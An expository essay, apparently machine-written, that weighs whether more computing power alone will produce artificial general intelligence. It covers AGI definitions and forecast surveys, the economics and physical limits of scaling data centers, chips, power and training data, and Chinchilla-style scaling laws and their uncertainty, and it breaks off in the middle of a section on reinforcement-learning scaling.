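# Whether more computing power alone will produce artificial general intelligence, and how that case differs from goals that are only imagined and funded

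## The claim, the objection and the terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that does most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Several of the largest AI companies are trying to build one, and forecasters disagree about when or whether they will succeed. One argument in that debate is based on computing power, or compute. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), says that the compute used to build the largest AI systems has grown about fourfold each year for a decade. The systems became more capable as the compute grew. According to the argument, if this growth continues, AGI is likely even without new ideas about how minds work.

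The objection is that a large budget and a vivid picture of the goal do not show that anyone can reach it. Critics compare AGI with the search for extraterrestrial intelligence and with crewed missions to Mars. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, in *Ways to think about AGI* (2024), preferred to compare it with the Apollo program. Apollo's engineers had theories of gravity and rockets, could work out how much thrust and fuel a given weight needed, and knew how far away the Moon was. Evans argued that AGI researchers have no equivalent theory and do not know why their models work so well, how much better the models can get, or how far there is to go. Earlier optimists were in the same position, including the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who in 1970 expected a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years.

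Evans did not call AGI impossible and knew of no law of physics against it, but objected that expert opinion on the matter, for or against, rests on intuition. Evans also warned that defining AGI as something that grows more intelligent whenever it gets more compute assumes the conclusion.

That essay dates from May 2024, and the technology has advanced a lot since. Genewein and colleagues say that AI systems can now, at high cost, produce a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and translate a 500,000-line program into another language in under two weeks. The dispute is now about whether more computing power alone will turn a working technology, rather than one that is only imagined, into artificial general intelligence.

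### Networks, training and loss

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are programs made of many simple units in layers, loosely inspired by the neurons of a brain. A number called a weight sets how strongly one unit affects another in the next layer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network for images, where the first layers might detect edges and simple shapes and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. These detectors emerge during training, when an algorithm runs the network on examples, measures its mistakes and adjusts the weights to reduce them, without a programmer writing the detectors.

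A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers first train to predict text. Given the beginning of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Loss measures how badly the model predicts. It is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large body of text. The loss on a single token is about 0.69 if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, about 4.6 if it gave one in a hundred, and zero if it gave a probability of one. After this first stage, developers usually train the model further on tasks, for instance by rewarding correct answers in mathematics or working computer code.

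Running the finished model is called inference. It used to take little compute compared with training, but many newer models write out long chains of intermediate reasoning before they answer, which takes a lot of compute.

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. (The similar term FLOPS usually means operations per second, a measure of speed.) A common rule of thumb for LLMs is six FLOP per weight for every token of training text. By that rule, training a small model of 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens takes roughly 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Bengio and colleagues also use "compute" to mean the chips, software and data centers. The forecasting argument relies on the narrower sense, the number of operations, because forecasters plot that number against results.

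### From Moravec to scaling laws

The argument is older than LLMs. In the 1970s, the roboticist Hans Moravec held that AI lagged because computers were too weak. In *Mind Children* (1988), he estimated the brain's processing power and extended the trend of falling computer prices to predict roughly when affordable machines would match it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil treated exponential growth as a general law of information technology and, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), expected machines to reach human-level intelligence by 2029. Both extrapolated hardware trends and expected the software to follow, in Kurzweil's case largely from the study of the brain. Neither had a training method with measured improvements from more compute. Today's version of the argument has firmer support from scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that give a model's loss as a function of compute, model size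 and amount of data.

### Two claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that compute will produce AGI may mean either of two things. The strict scaling claim is that today's methods will reach AGI with enough additional compute and data. The broad scaling claim is that abundant compute makes AGI likely because people or AI systems will use it to find whatever ideas are still missing. The same evidence can count against the strict claim and for the broad one, as a case from LLM design shows.

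Most LLMs use a design called the transformer, which compares every token with the others to work out which ones matter. Doubling the length of a text therefore roughly quadruples that part of the work. Designs with "linear attention" avoid this by keeping a fixed-size running memory. The difficulty is deciding what to keep in it, and human experts typically need months to produce one leading design.

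In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave the search for new network designs to an AI system. One part of the system proposes a design and writes the code, a second trains and tests it, and a third analyzes the result to guide later proposals. The system ran 1,773 experiments on tiny networks of 20 million weights, and 1,350 of the designs beat DeltaNet, a design by human researchers. The team retested about 150 of these at 340 million weights, where 105 beat the best existing designs, and then trained five at 1.3 billion weights. The best of the five averaged 0.97 points higher than DeltaNet on a set of standard tests, while Mamba2, the strongest human design in the comparison, averaged 0.34 points higher. The number of successful designs rose almost in a straight line with the number of experiments.

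These gains count against the strict claim in that they did not come from enlarging the old design. But they came from using compute, as the broad claim predicts, and the first stage alone took about 10,000 hours of processor time.

The evidence is modest in both directions. A gain of less than one point is weak evidence on whether a much larger version of the old design would fall short of AGI. The winning designs mostly recombine known components. Xu and colleagues had an LLM classify the sources of the design ideas, and it attributed about half to papers by human researchers and 10 percent to the system's own invention. Among the 105 best designs, the invented share was 6.6 percent. The five finalists trained on as much text as DeltaNet but processed it 18 to 32 percent more slowly on the same hardware, so some of the improvement may come from extra computation per token.

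Liu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, removed that problem by giving every design the same total FLOP, so designs that needed more compute per token saw less text. Their team of sixteen AI agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had 80 rounds of research, and its best design, scaled up to 1.3 billion weights, beat the baseline in every category of test. But the results depended on more than compute. The search stalled early when the researchers removed the different scientific backgrounds they had written for the agents, and the same number of rounds produced weaker designs when they divided turns evenly instead of favoring agents with good results.

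*AutoResearch-RL* (2026), a paper on an agent that keeps rewriting the training code of a small LLM, ends with the purest form of the broad claim, that compute will replace human researchers' time as the limit on how fast new algorithms appear. The paper presents this as a vision, based on experiments with a single processor. All three projects refined a kind of system that people had already invented. The broad claim must also cover conceptual breakthroughs, meaning new methods or understanding that nobody could have reached by enlarging the old method, and these would be a harder test.

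### What counts as AGI

Definitions of AGI differ in how much work the machine must do, how well and at what price. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, defines AGI as a system that does most economically valuable work at or above human level across many domains. For Bengio and colleagues, the system must do "all or almost all cognitive tasks". The most exact definition comes from a standing panel of experts and practiced forecasters, reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It requires a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. A system that excelled at most office work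 but failed in a few professions could be AGI under RAND's definition but not under the panel's.

The choice of target can move a forecast by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Some of them forecast "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Their combined forecast gave this a 50 percent chance by 2047. Others forecast "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their 50 percent date was 2116.

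The gap of 69 years is odd because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every job. Sarma and colleagues explain the later date by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption", which rules this out. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and do not claim to know the cause. One possible cause is the order of the questions. Before giving dates for full automation, people had considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. A gap of more than sixty years also appeared in 2016 and 2022.

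Even with one fixed definition, the form of the question changed the forecasts greatly. Respondents who named the year when high-level machine intelligence would have a 50 percent chance of existing put it 17 years away, while the answers of those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34 years.

More recent forecasts are also hard to compare. In April and May 2026 the median expert on the panel gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median year was 2050. On the forecasting site Metaculus the median in early 2026 was about 2033, but Sarma and colleagues note that the site's criteria are easier to meet than many definitions. A date for AGI therefore means little without the forecaster's definition of it. It also matters whether that definition includes physical work. The two survey questions from 2023 covered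 surgery and truck driving, and a machine could do most intellectual work well before any robot could do those.

### The main camps

Sarma and colleagues sort expert views into three groups. Scaling maximalists expect larger versions of current designs and AI-assisted research to produce AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Paradigm shift advocates think that current methods are a sound foundation but not enough by themselves. Some of them expect a few targeted innovations to lead to AGI in the 2030s or 2040s, while others, who see deeper limits, expect it in the 2050s or later. The computer scientist Yann LeCun belongs to this second group. Economic skeptics may accept an early date for AGI but doubt that it will change the economy quickly.

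The groups do not correspond exactly to the two scaling claims. Scaling maximalists, as RAND describes them, already count on AI systems to help with research, which is part of the broad claim. A paradigm shift advocate can reject the strict claim and still think that compute will speed up the search for the new paradigm. RAND also describes a more pessimistic variant, in which current systems cannot invent the designs AGI would need, so people will have to. That view also counts against the broad claim, at least where the claim relies on AI systems to do the inventing.

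The objection about budgets and visions concerns what counts as evidence and does not belong to any of these groups. It includes no predicted date for AGI, and someone who raises it may even expect AGI soon.

### The links in the argument

To get from money to AGI, the strict argument needs four links to hold.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that the number of operations a dollar buys grows about 1.5 times each year and that spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times, so total compute grows a little under fourfold. They multiply this by three for algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that need less compute for the same result, and get roughly tenfold yearly growth in what they call effective compute. Algorithmic progress depends on new ideas, most of them small. A forecaster who extrapolates effective compute is therefore assuming a steady supply of new methods, which goes somewhat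 beyond the strict claim that more computing power alone will produce artificial general intelligence.

For more compute alone to produce artificial general intelligence, it has to lower loss, as scaling laws describe, and lower loss has to bring abilities that people care about, such as proving a theorem or finding a fault in a program. The second step is less certain. Genewein and colleagues consider the growth of compute fairly easy to forecast, but find it hard to forecast how that growth will translate into capabilities.

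Finally, gaining more abilities does not make a system generally intelligent if it still lacks basic ones. Bengio and colleagues described the leading systems of early 2026 as "jagged" because they answered expert-level science questions but struggled to count the objects in an image.

Doubts about the links compound. If, for illustration, each link has an 80 percent chance of holding when the ones before it hold, the chance that all four hold is about 41 percent. The broad claim is less fragile because, if larger models stop gaining abilities, researchers and AI systems can still use the compute to look for a better method. That works only if more experiments can find the missing ideas. Investment figures, however large, bear directly on only the first link.

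## How money becomes computing power, and how long that can go on

The first link, from money to computing power, is the best documented of the four. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. They expect to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion for the full year. Some of that pays for things other than AI. But according to *AI data centers*, a collection of findings by the research group Epoch AI, investment in AI data centers and their hardware and networks in the United States came to 1.4 percent of GDP in the first quarter of 2026.

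### From dollars to operations

A typical one-gigawatt data center, which draws enough electricity for roughly a million American homes, costs about $38 billion up front and another $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Servers make up about 60 percent of the total cost of ownership and age quickly, so a company has to keep spending just to maintain the computing power it has. In Epoch AI's model, the full annual cost is about $13 billion if the servers last three years and $7 billion if they last seven.

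Analysts count chips in "H100 equivalents", after an Nvidia chip that can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. The total FLOP of a training run is the number of chips, times their speed, times the fraction of that speed they achieve in practice, times the run's length in seconds. For example, Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* reports that Meta trained its model Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s for 72 days, using about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At full speed the chips would have done about 10²⁶, so they achieved roughly 40 percent of their full speed.

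The largest known AI data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s. Running for the same 72 days at the same efficiency, it would perform nearly 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. In mid-2026, the largest training run with a public estimate was Grok 4's, which Epoch AI estimates used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 the performance that a dollar buys in AI chips has grown 1.49-fold a year. Multiplying growth in cost by growth in performance per dollar gives 3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2, close to the measured growth in compute. The match is rough, because the figures cover different periods and the fivefold estimate could be anywhere from four to six. The lower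 estimate by Genewein and colleagues assumes slower growth in spending.

Most of the growth in computing power comes from higher spending, which adds about 1.8 doublings a year, while better chips add about 0.6. Chip performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

Developers have also let training runs last longer. Training time for the leading models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in compute since 2018 to longer runs. This source of growth is nearly used up, because a run that starts later with better chips and methods can overtake one that started earlier.

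In a simple model, extending a training run stops helping beyond a certain length. Suppose that hardware and algorithms together improve at a steady rate g, and that a run uses only what was available on its first day. A run of length d that has to finish on a given date then yields effective computing power proportional to d × e^(−gd), which is largest when d = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that hardware improves by a factor of 1.35 a year and algorithms by a factor of 3. That makes g the natural logarithm of 4.05, or about 1.4 a year, and the best length about 8.6 months. If past trends continue, the longest runs will reach that length around 2027, with an estimated range of 2025 to 2029. After that, keeping training compute growing at the old rate will require adding chips faster.

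### Why one run cannot keep outgrowing the supply

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the computing power used in a training run grows fivefold a year and the supply of chips grows 2.5-fold, the run's share of the supply doubles every year.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, estimates that a single leading training run occupies about 2.5 percent of the world's installed AI computing power while it is under way. If the length of runs stays fixed, that share doubles each year, reaching 80 percent after five years and 100 percent after about 5.3 years, around the start of 2031. For any starting share s, the time to reach 100 percent, in years, is log(1/s) ÷ log(5/2.5). A starting share four times smaller would delay the date by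 only two years.

In practice the ceiling is lower, because no company controls all the chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. A training run that starts at 2.5 percent and doubles its share every year would reach 15 percent in about 2.6 years, in 2028, leaving nothing for experiments or customers.

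A company can put this off by taking a larger share of the world's supply of computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15 to 20 percent at the end of 2025. If two companies start with 20 percent and quadruple their computing power each year while the world's total triples, they hold about 80 percent within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as the industry does.

For computing power to grow fourfold a year at that point, the industry would have to multiply its spending by about 2.7 each year, even if chips kept improving at the current rate. Spending on AI infrastructure is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 percent of world output. It would have to reach about $7 trillion after two years and $19 trillion after three. Epoch AI thinks growth like this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up the economy dramatically.

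### Electricity and construction

The 2024 study estimated the largest training run that each of four physical limits would allow by 2030. It concluded that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be possible, and that electricity would be the first limit reached.

| Limit | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) | Basis of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, with training spread over many US sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 2 to 45 GW for one developer |
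| Chip manufacture | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents for training |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens |
| Delays inside the computation | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | Minimum time for each training step |

The electricity estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, whose chips and supporting equipment needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, lower-precision arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would draw roughly 200 times as much power as Llama's, or about 6 gigawatts. In a later analysis with the electricity research institute EPRI, Epoch AI forecast that the largest runs of 2030 would draw between 4 and 16 gigawatts.

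The record for power capacity at a single AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which is growth by a factor of about 2.3 a year. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power has doubled every seven months, or a factor of about 3.3 a year. The difference implies that computing power per watt is rising about 43 percent a year, close to the 40 percent that Epoch AI measured separately for leading chips.

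Few countries could supply the electricity for a much larger buildout. Thirty gigawatts for AI would be about 25 percent of generating capacity in Japan, 50 percent in France and 90 percent in the United Kingdom, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. The United States has about 1,200 gigawatts of capacity, so the main difficulty there is getting enough power to one place on time. Developers can build their own gas or solar plants, or divide a training run among several sites, as Google has done.

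Time may be a tighter constraint than the total amount of power. A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build. In a 2025 analysis, Epoch AI estimated that buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, upgrading a chip factory takes about two years, and building a new leading-edge factory takes four to five. Each tenfold increase in a company's compute therefore adds about a year between the decision to invest and the finished model. Investors who want to see returns before committing ten times as much have to wait longer at each step. On this reasoning, a trillion-dollar computing cluster would arrive around 2035, instead of around 2030 as the trend would imply.

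The predicted slowdown has not yet appeared in the leading companies' budgets. The analysis assumed that OpenAI's compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports in November 2026 that OpenAI's spending on compute is growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. But Fitzgerald notes that Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered data center capacity late.

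### Chips and the traffic between them

In 2025 the scarce items were high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to an AI processor, and advanced packaging, which joins the memory and processor in one unit. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the supply of processors was not the bottleneck. Memory now makes up 63 percent of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52 percent at the start of 2024.

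Even so, production has outpaced the 2024 study's projection that about 100 million H100 equivalents might be available for training by 2030. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million in total by the end of 2025. If that total grows 2.5 times a year, it will pass 100 million before the end of 2027 and reach about 2 billion by the end of 2030. A training run on 100 million would then need only 5 percent of them. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

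Having enough chips does not guarantee that they can work together. Each training step needs the results of the one before, and adding chips does little to shorten the minimum time for a step. Developers can process more text per step instead, but beyond a certain amount the extra text teaches the model less. The 2024 study estimated that this would matter only above 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* puts the threshold at around 10²⁸ FLOP, only about 20 times the size of Grok 4's run. Processing much more text per step might overcome the problem.

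### Training data

*AI in 2030* estimates that people have written between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ tokens of public text. The datasets used to train language models have grown by a factor of 2.7 a year, and at that rate a single training run could use all of this text before 2030, possibly before 2027.

Developers have two substitutes for human-written text. One is images, video and audio, which might enlarge the stock of training data tenfold or more if training on them improves the abilities that developers want. The other is synthetic data, which AI models generate. A model attempts many problems whose answers a program can check, and developers use the results for further training. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 this way. Epoch AI estimates that tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems led to trillions of tokens of generated text.

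Producing synthetic data also takes a lot of compute, so developers could keep using their chips even with a shortage of human text. But synthetic data works best in fields such as mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. It is uncertain how far the benefits extend to other work.

*Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on an internet forum, combines this doubt with the limits on spending. It argues that natural text will run out at about the time growth in training compute becomes three to four times slower, between 2027 and 2029. Training on reasoning problems might then mostly draw out abilities the model already had. In that case, progress comparable to the roughly six years of scaling after ChatGPT could take another 20 to 25 years. The essay's timing for compute fits the supply arithmetic above fairly well, but its pessimism about synthetic data is much more speculative.

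### How long investors will pay

Anthropic's building program tests how willing lenders are to finance computing power. The company announced a $50 billion investment in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the program. In the largest deal, investors committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys chips, leases them to Anthropic for five years, and repays the debt from the lease payments. If Anthropic stops paying, the chip supplier Broadcom covers most of the possible losses on $30 billion of that debt. Lenders accepted 5.75 percent interest on the largest guaranteed portion but wanted 8.5 percent on the $4.5 billion without a guarantee.

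Epoch AI concluded in August 2026 that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit. That seems right for the near term, but most of the lenders were relying on guarantees from Broadcom or, for the data centers, from Google. Both suppliers profit from the same boom, so a downturn could weaken the borrower and the guarantor at the same time.

Investors have become more nervous since then. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, $31.8 billion more than the cash their operations generated, according to PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*. Only Microsoft generated enough to cover its spending. In a Bank of America survey in November, 52 percent of fund managers expected at least one of the big data center operators to announce a spending cut within six months.

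Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report, says that the largest technology companies lost nearly $900 billion in market value after their quarterly results. Investment plans are still growing. SpaceX expects to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and tentatively plans $278 billion for 2027. These market losses and investment plans matter a great deal for whether compute keeps growing, but they don't settle whether AGI is achievable.

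### A trend that depends on decisions

Spending and construction are ahead of Epoch AI's earlier projections. In 2024, Epoch AI thought that sites of 1 to 5 GW were likely by 2030, and one of about 1.1 GW was running by mid-2026. *AI in 2030* projected that training costs would multiply by two to three each year, but the current estimate is 3.5. The analysis of lead times projected that Meta's Hyperion data center would arrive in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now expects it to have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028.

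Training runs are harder to judge because companies publish little about their newest models, and Epoch AI says it has limited data on them after early 2025. If Grok 4's training run was still the largest in mid-2026, training compute would have to grow about 3.8 times a year to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030. That is below the historical rate, so the projection remains plausible.

GPT-5 has already broken this pattern. Earlier GPT models were each about 100 times larger than the one before, and at that rate GPT-5 would have used about 10²⁷ FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Instead, OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to scale up the later stages of training, and that market pressure left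 it little time to do so. The company's total spending on research compute still rose.

An exponential trend is one in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. Training compute has followed such a trend because investors have provided larger sums and engineers have got larger clusters to work, and the trend will last only as long as both continue. Radioactive decay is also exponential, but a law of nature fixes the fraction of the material that decays each year, whatever anyone decides.

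Other fast-growing technologies show that such rates can be temporary. Mobile phone use grew fastest from 1980 to 1987, when it doubled every year. Chip designers long relied on Dennard scaling, the rule that smaller transistors need proportionally less power, until it stopped holding for microprocessors.

Training compute would still grow after the trend ended. If developers kept their training budgets flat, better chips alone would increase the compute of a run by about 49 percent a year. At that rate, the fivefold increase that now takes one year would take about four.

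## How computing power lowers prediction error

More compute lets a developer train a larger model, train it on more text, or both. Either change lowers the model's loss, and the improvement is regular enough that researchers can forecast a large training run's loss by fitting a curve to the results of smaller ones.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that prediction error, or loss, falls as a power law in model size, data and compute. This means that each tenfold increase in compute, for example, cuts the loss by the same proportion. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The network's shape, such as its number of layers, made little difference.

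Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to use most of any extra compute to train larger models. With ten times the compute, the model should grow 5.5-fold and its training text only 1.8-fold. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and found that model size and training text should grow at about the same rate, or roughly 3.2-fold each. To test this, they trained a model named Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but a quarter of the weights (70 billion) and more than four times the text (1.4 trillion tokens). Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks.

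### The formula and its corrected numbers

Hoffmann and colleagues summarized their runs in one formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because nobody can know for certain which word a writer will choose next. The second term is the extra loss from having only N weights, and the third is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. Together, these two terms are the reducible loss. A and B set their size, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. Doubling N divides the second term by 2^α. Compute, C, is about 6ND by the six-FLOP rule.

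The original values of the five constants were inaccurate. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the runs from the positions and colors of the dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and that the paper had rounded β enough to bias its predictions. The original formula implied about 70 tokens per weight, although Chinchilla itself had trained on 20. The corrected formula implies about 20:

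L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Another problem is that the models' reported sizes differ by up to 15.2 percent from those a standard calculation gives, as Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) noticed in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*. They repeated the fit with three versions of the sizes, and the results hardly changed.

### What ten times the compute buys

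For a fixed compute budget, loss is lowest when αA/N^α equals βB/D^β, because shifting compute between model size and training text then no longer lowers it. For Chinchilla's planned budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, the best split under the corrected formula is about 72 billion weights and 1.33 trillion tokens. The two reducible terms are then about 0.081 and 0.077, which add up to about 0.157, and the total loss is 1.974.

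If the developer keeps choosing the best split, the reducible loss falls in proportion to C^(−0.178), where 0.178 is αβ/(α + β). Ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by about 34 percent, from 0.157 to 0.104. Total loss falls by less than 3 percent, from 1.974 to 1.922. The model's typical probability for the right token (the geometric mean) rises from 13.9 to 14.6 percent. An ideal predictor would reach 16.2 percent.

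Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.178), or about 49 times the compute. When training compute grows fivefold a year, that increase takes about 2.4 years. If budgets stayed flat and only chips improved, at 49 percent a year, it would take almost ten years. With the uncorrected constants, the factor would be about 88.

Developers often depart from the best split on purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that 20 tokens per weight minimizes loss only for a given amount of training computing power and ignores the computing power needed to run the model afterward. Suppose a developer uses as much computing power as Chinchilla's training did, but trains a model a quarter of the recommended size on four times the text. By the corrected formula, the model's reducible loss is about 12 percent higher, but it needs only a quarter as much computing power to process each token.

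### An observed regularity

The formula describes the results of a few hundred training runs, and researchers disagree about why it works. One family of explanations starts from the data, in which some facts and skills appear constantly and others very rarely. If their frequencies follow a power law and the model learns the common ones first, its loss will follow a power law too.

Liu and Gore (2026) argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that the way loss falls with compute comes mostly from the networks and how they learn. A language model's last step, softmax, turns scores into probabilities. As the model becomes more confident, softmax shrinks the corrections it receives, so one part of the loss falls as the inverse cube root of training time. Another part comes from crowding, since a network stores more features than it has separate dimensions for, and another from layers that do similar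 work and partly average out one another's errors. In their account, α and β are both one third, and the reducible loss falls as C^(−1/6). This fits the Chinchilla runs and a second family of models well. Ten times the compute would cut the reducible loss by 32 percent, and halving it would take 64 times the compute, close to the figures from the corrected fit.

The two explanations differ on what could improve the returns. If Liu and Gore are right, better data and most design changes make A and B smaller but don't change the exponents, so each further halving requires about the same multiple of computing power as the last until someone finds a different kind of system. If the data determines the exponents, a different mix of text might change them. Liu and Gore present their view as a hypothesis that needs more testing.

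The formula also treats model size and data as independent. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found that increasing both together lowers loss more than the formula predicts. Their version raises the sum of the two reducible terms to a fitted power. On their own training runs, this cut the average error in predicting the largest models' loss from 5.17 percent to 0.70 percent. On another group's runs, it made little difference (2.31 percent against 2.46 percent).

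### Beyond the tested range

A good way to test a scaling law is to publish a forecast before the run. According to Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the description of one in a series of openly published models, the team registered a forecast for its largest run, which used 10²³ FLOP. The team made the forecast with 300 times less compute than the run took, and it came within 0.2 percent of the final loss.

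Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, give a reason not to rely too heavily on extrapolating curves fitted to training runs. They took four published sets of runs, including Chinchilla's and Llama 3's, and looked for curves that fit each set at least as well as the one the standard procedure returns. They then extended the curves to 300 times the largest compute in the set. The compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146 between the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves. Some of this spread arises because the standard procedure often misses the best fit. But on an artificial dataset, two curves within 1 percent of the best possible fit still gave compute estimates that differed 75-fold.

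The two results are compatible because loss falls so slowly as compute grows that a small error in the predicted loss can mean a large error in the compute needed to reach it. Near Chinchilla's compute budget, a 0.2 percent error in the loss corresponds to an error of only about 15 percent in compute, but a 3 percent error corresponds to a factor of 14.

The uncertainty in E, the floor on loss, matters more as loss approaches it. If the corrected formula held and all the compute were spent on predicting text, the reducible loss would be about 0.047 for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, and about 0.016 for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the size that Epoch AI thought possible by 2030. The difference between them is about the same as the standard error in E alone, which is 0.03. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) notes that at large enough budgets E dominates completely,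 and the formula is no longer useful for deciding how to train. Leaving E out does not solve the problem. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that doing so changed the fitted exponent for one family of models by nearly a factor of two.

The scaling law supports the forecast that somewhat larger runs of the same kind will have somewhat lower loss. It gives much weaker support to a forecast across another several-hundredfold increase in scale.

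### When fresh text runs short

Hoffmann and colleagues had more text than they needed, so every token their models trained on was new. If developers run out of new text, D stops growing and the third term stops shrinking. With D fixed at Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, even an infinitely large model would remove only about half of Chinchilla's reducible loss.

A network that is very large for its dataset, or that sees the same text too many times, begins to memorize the text, and its loss on new text can rise. The formula cannot represent this, because in it a larger model always has a lower loss. Developers can delay the problem with regularization, a set of techniques that discourage memorizing.

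Liu and Gore are more optimistic. They argue that loss falls mainly with the number of training steps, and that new tokens matter because each step normally uses some. If they are right, developers could keep improving a model by reusing a dataset, once it is large and varied enough. Their evidence comes mostly from runs with plenty of fresh text, so it does not show how many times a developer can repeat a dataset before the gains stop.

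### Practice with rewards

Developers can also use compute after this first stage of text prediction, called pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. A common method has the model write 16 answers to the same mathematics problem. A program checks each answer and compares its reward with the group's average. If four answers are right and a right answer earns 1, the average is 0.25, so the right answers score 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. Training then adjusts the weights to make the better answers more likely. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

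The measure of success is now the share of problems solved, which cannot exceed 100 percent, so a different curve fits. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, use an S-curve:

R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^s)

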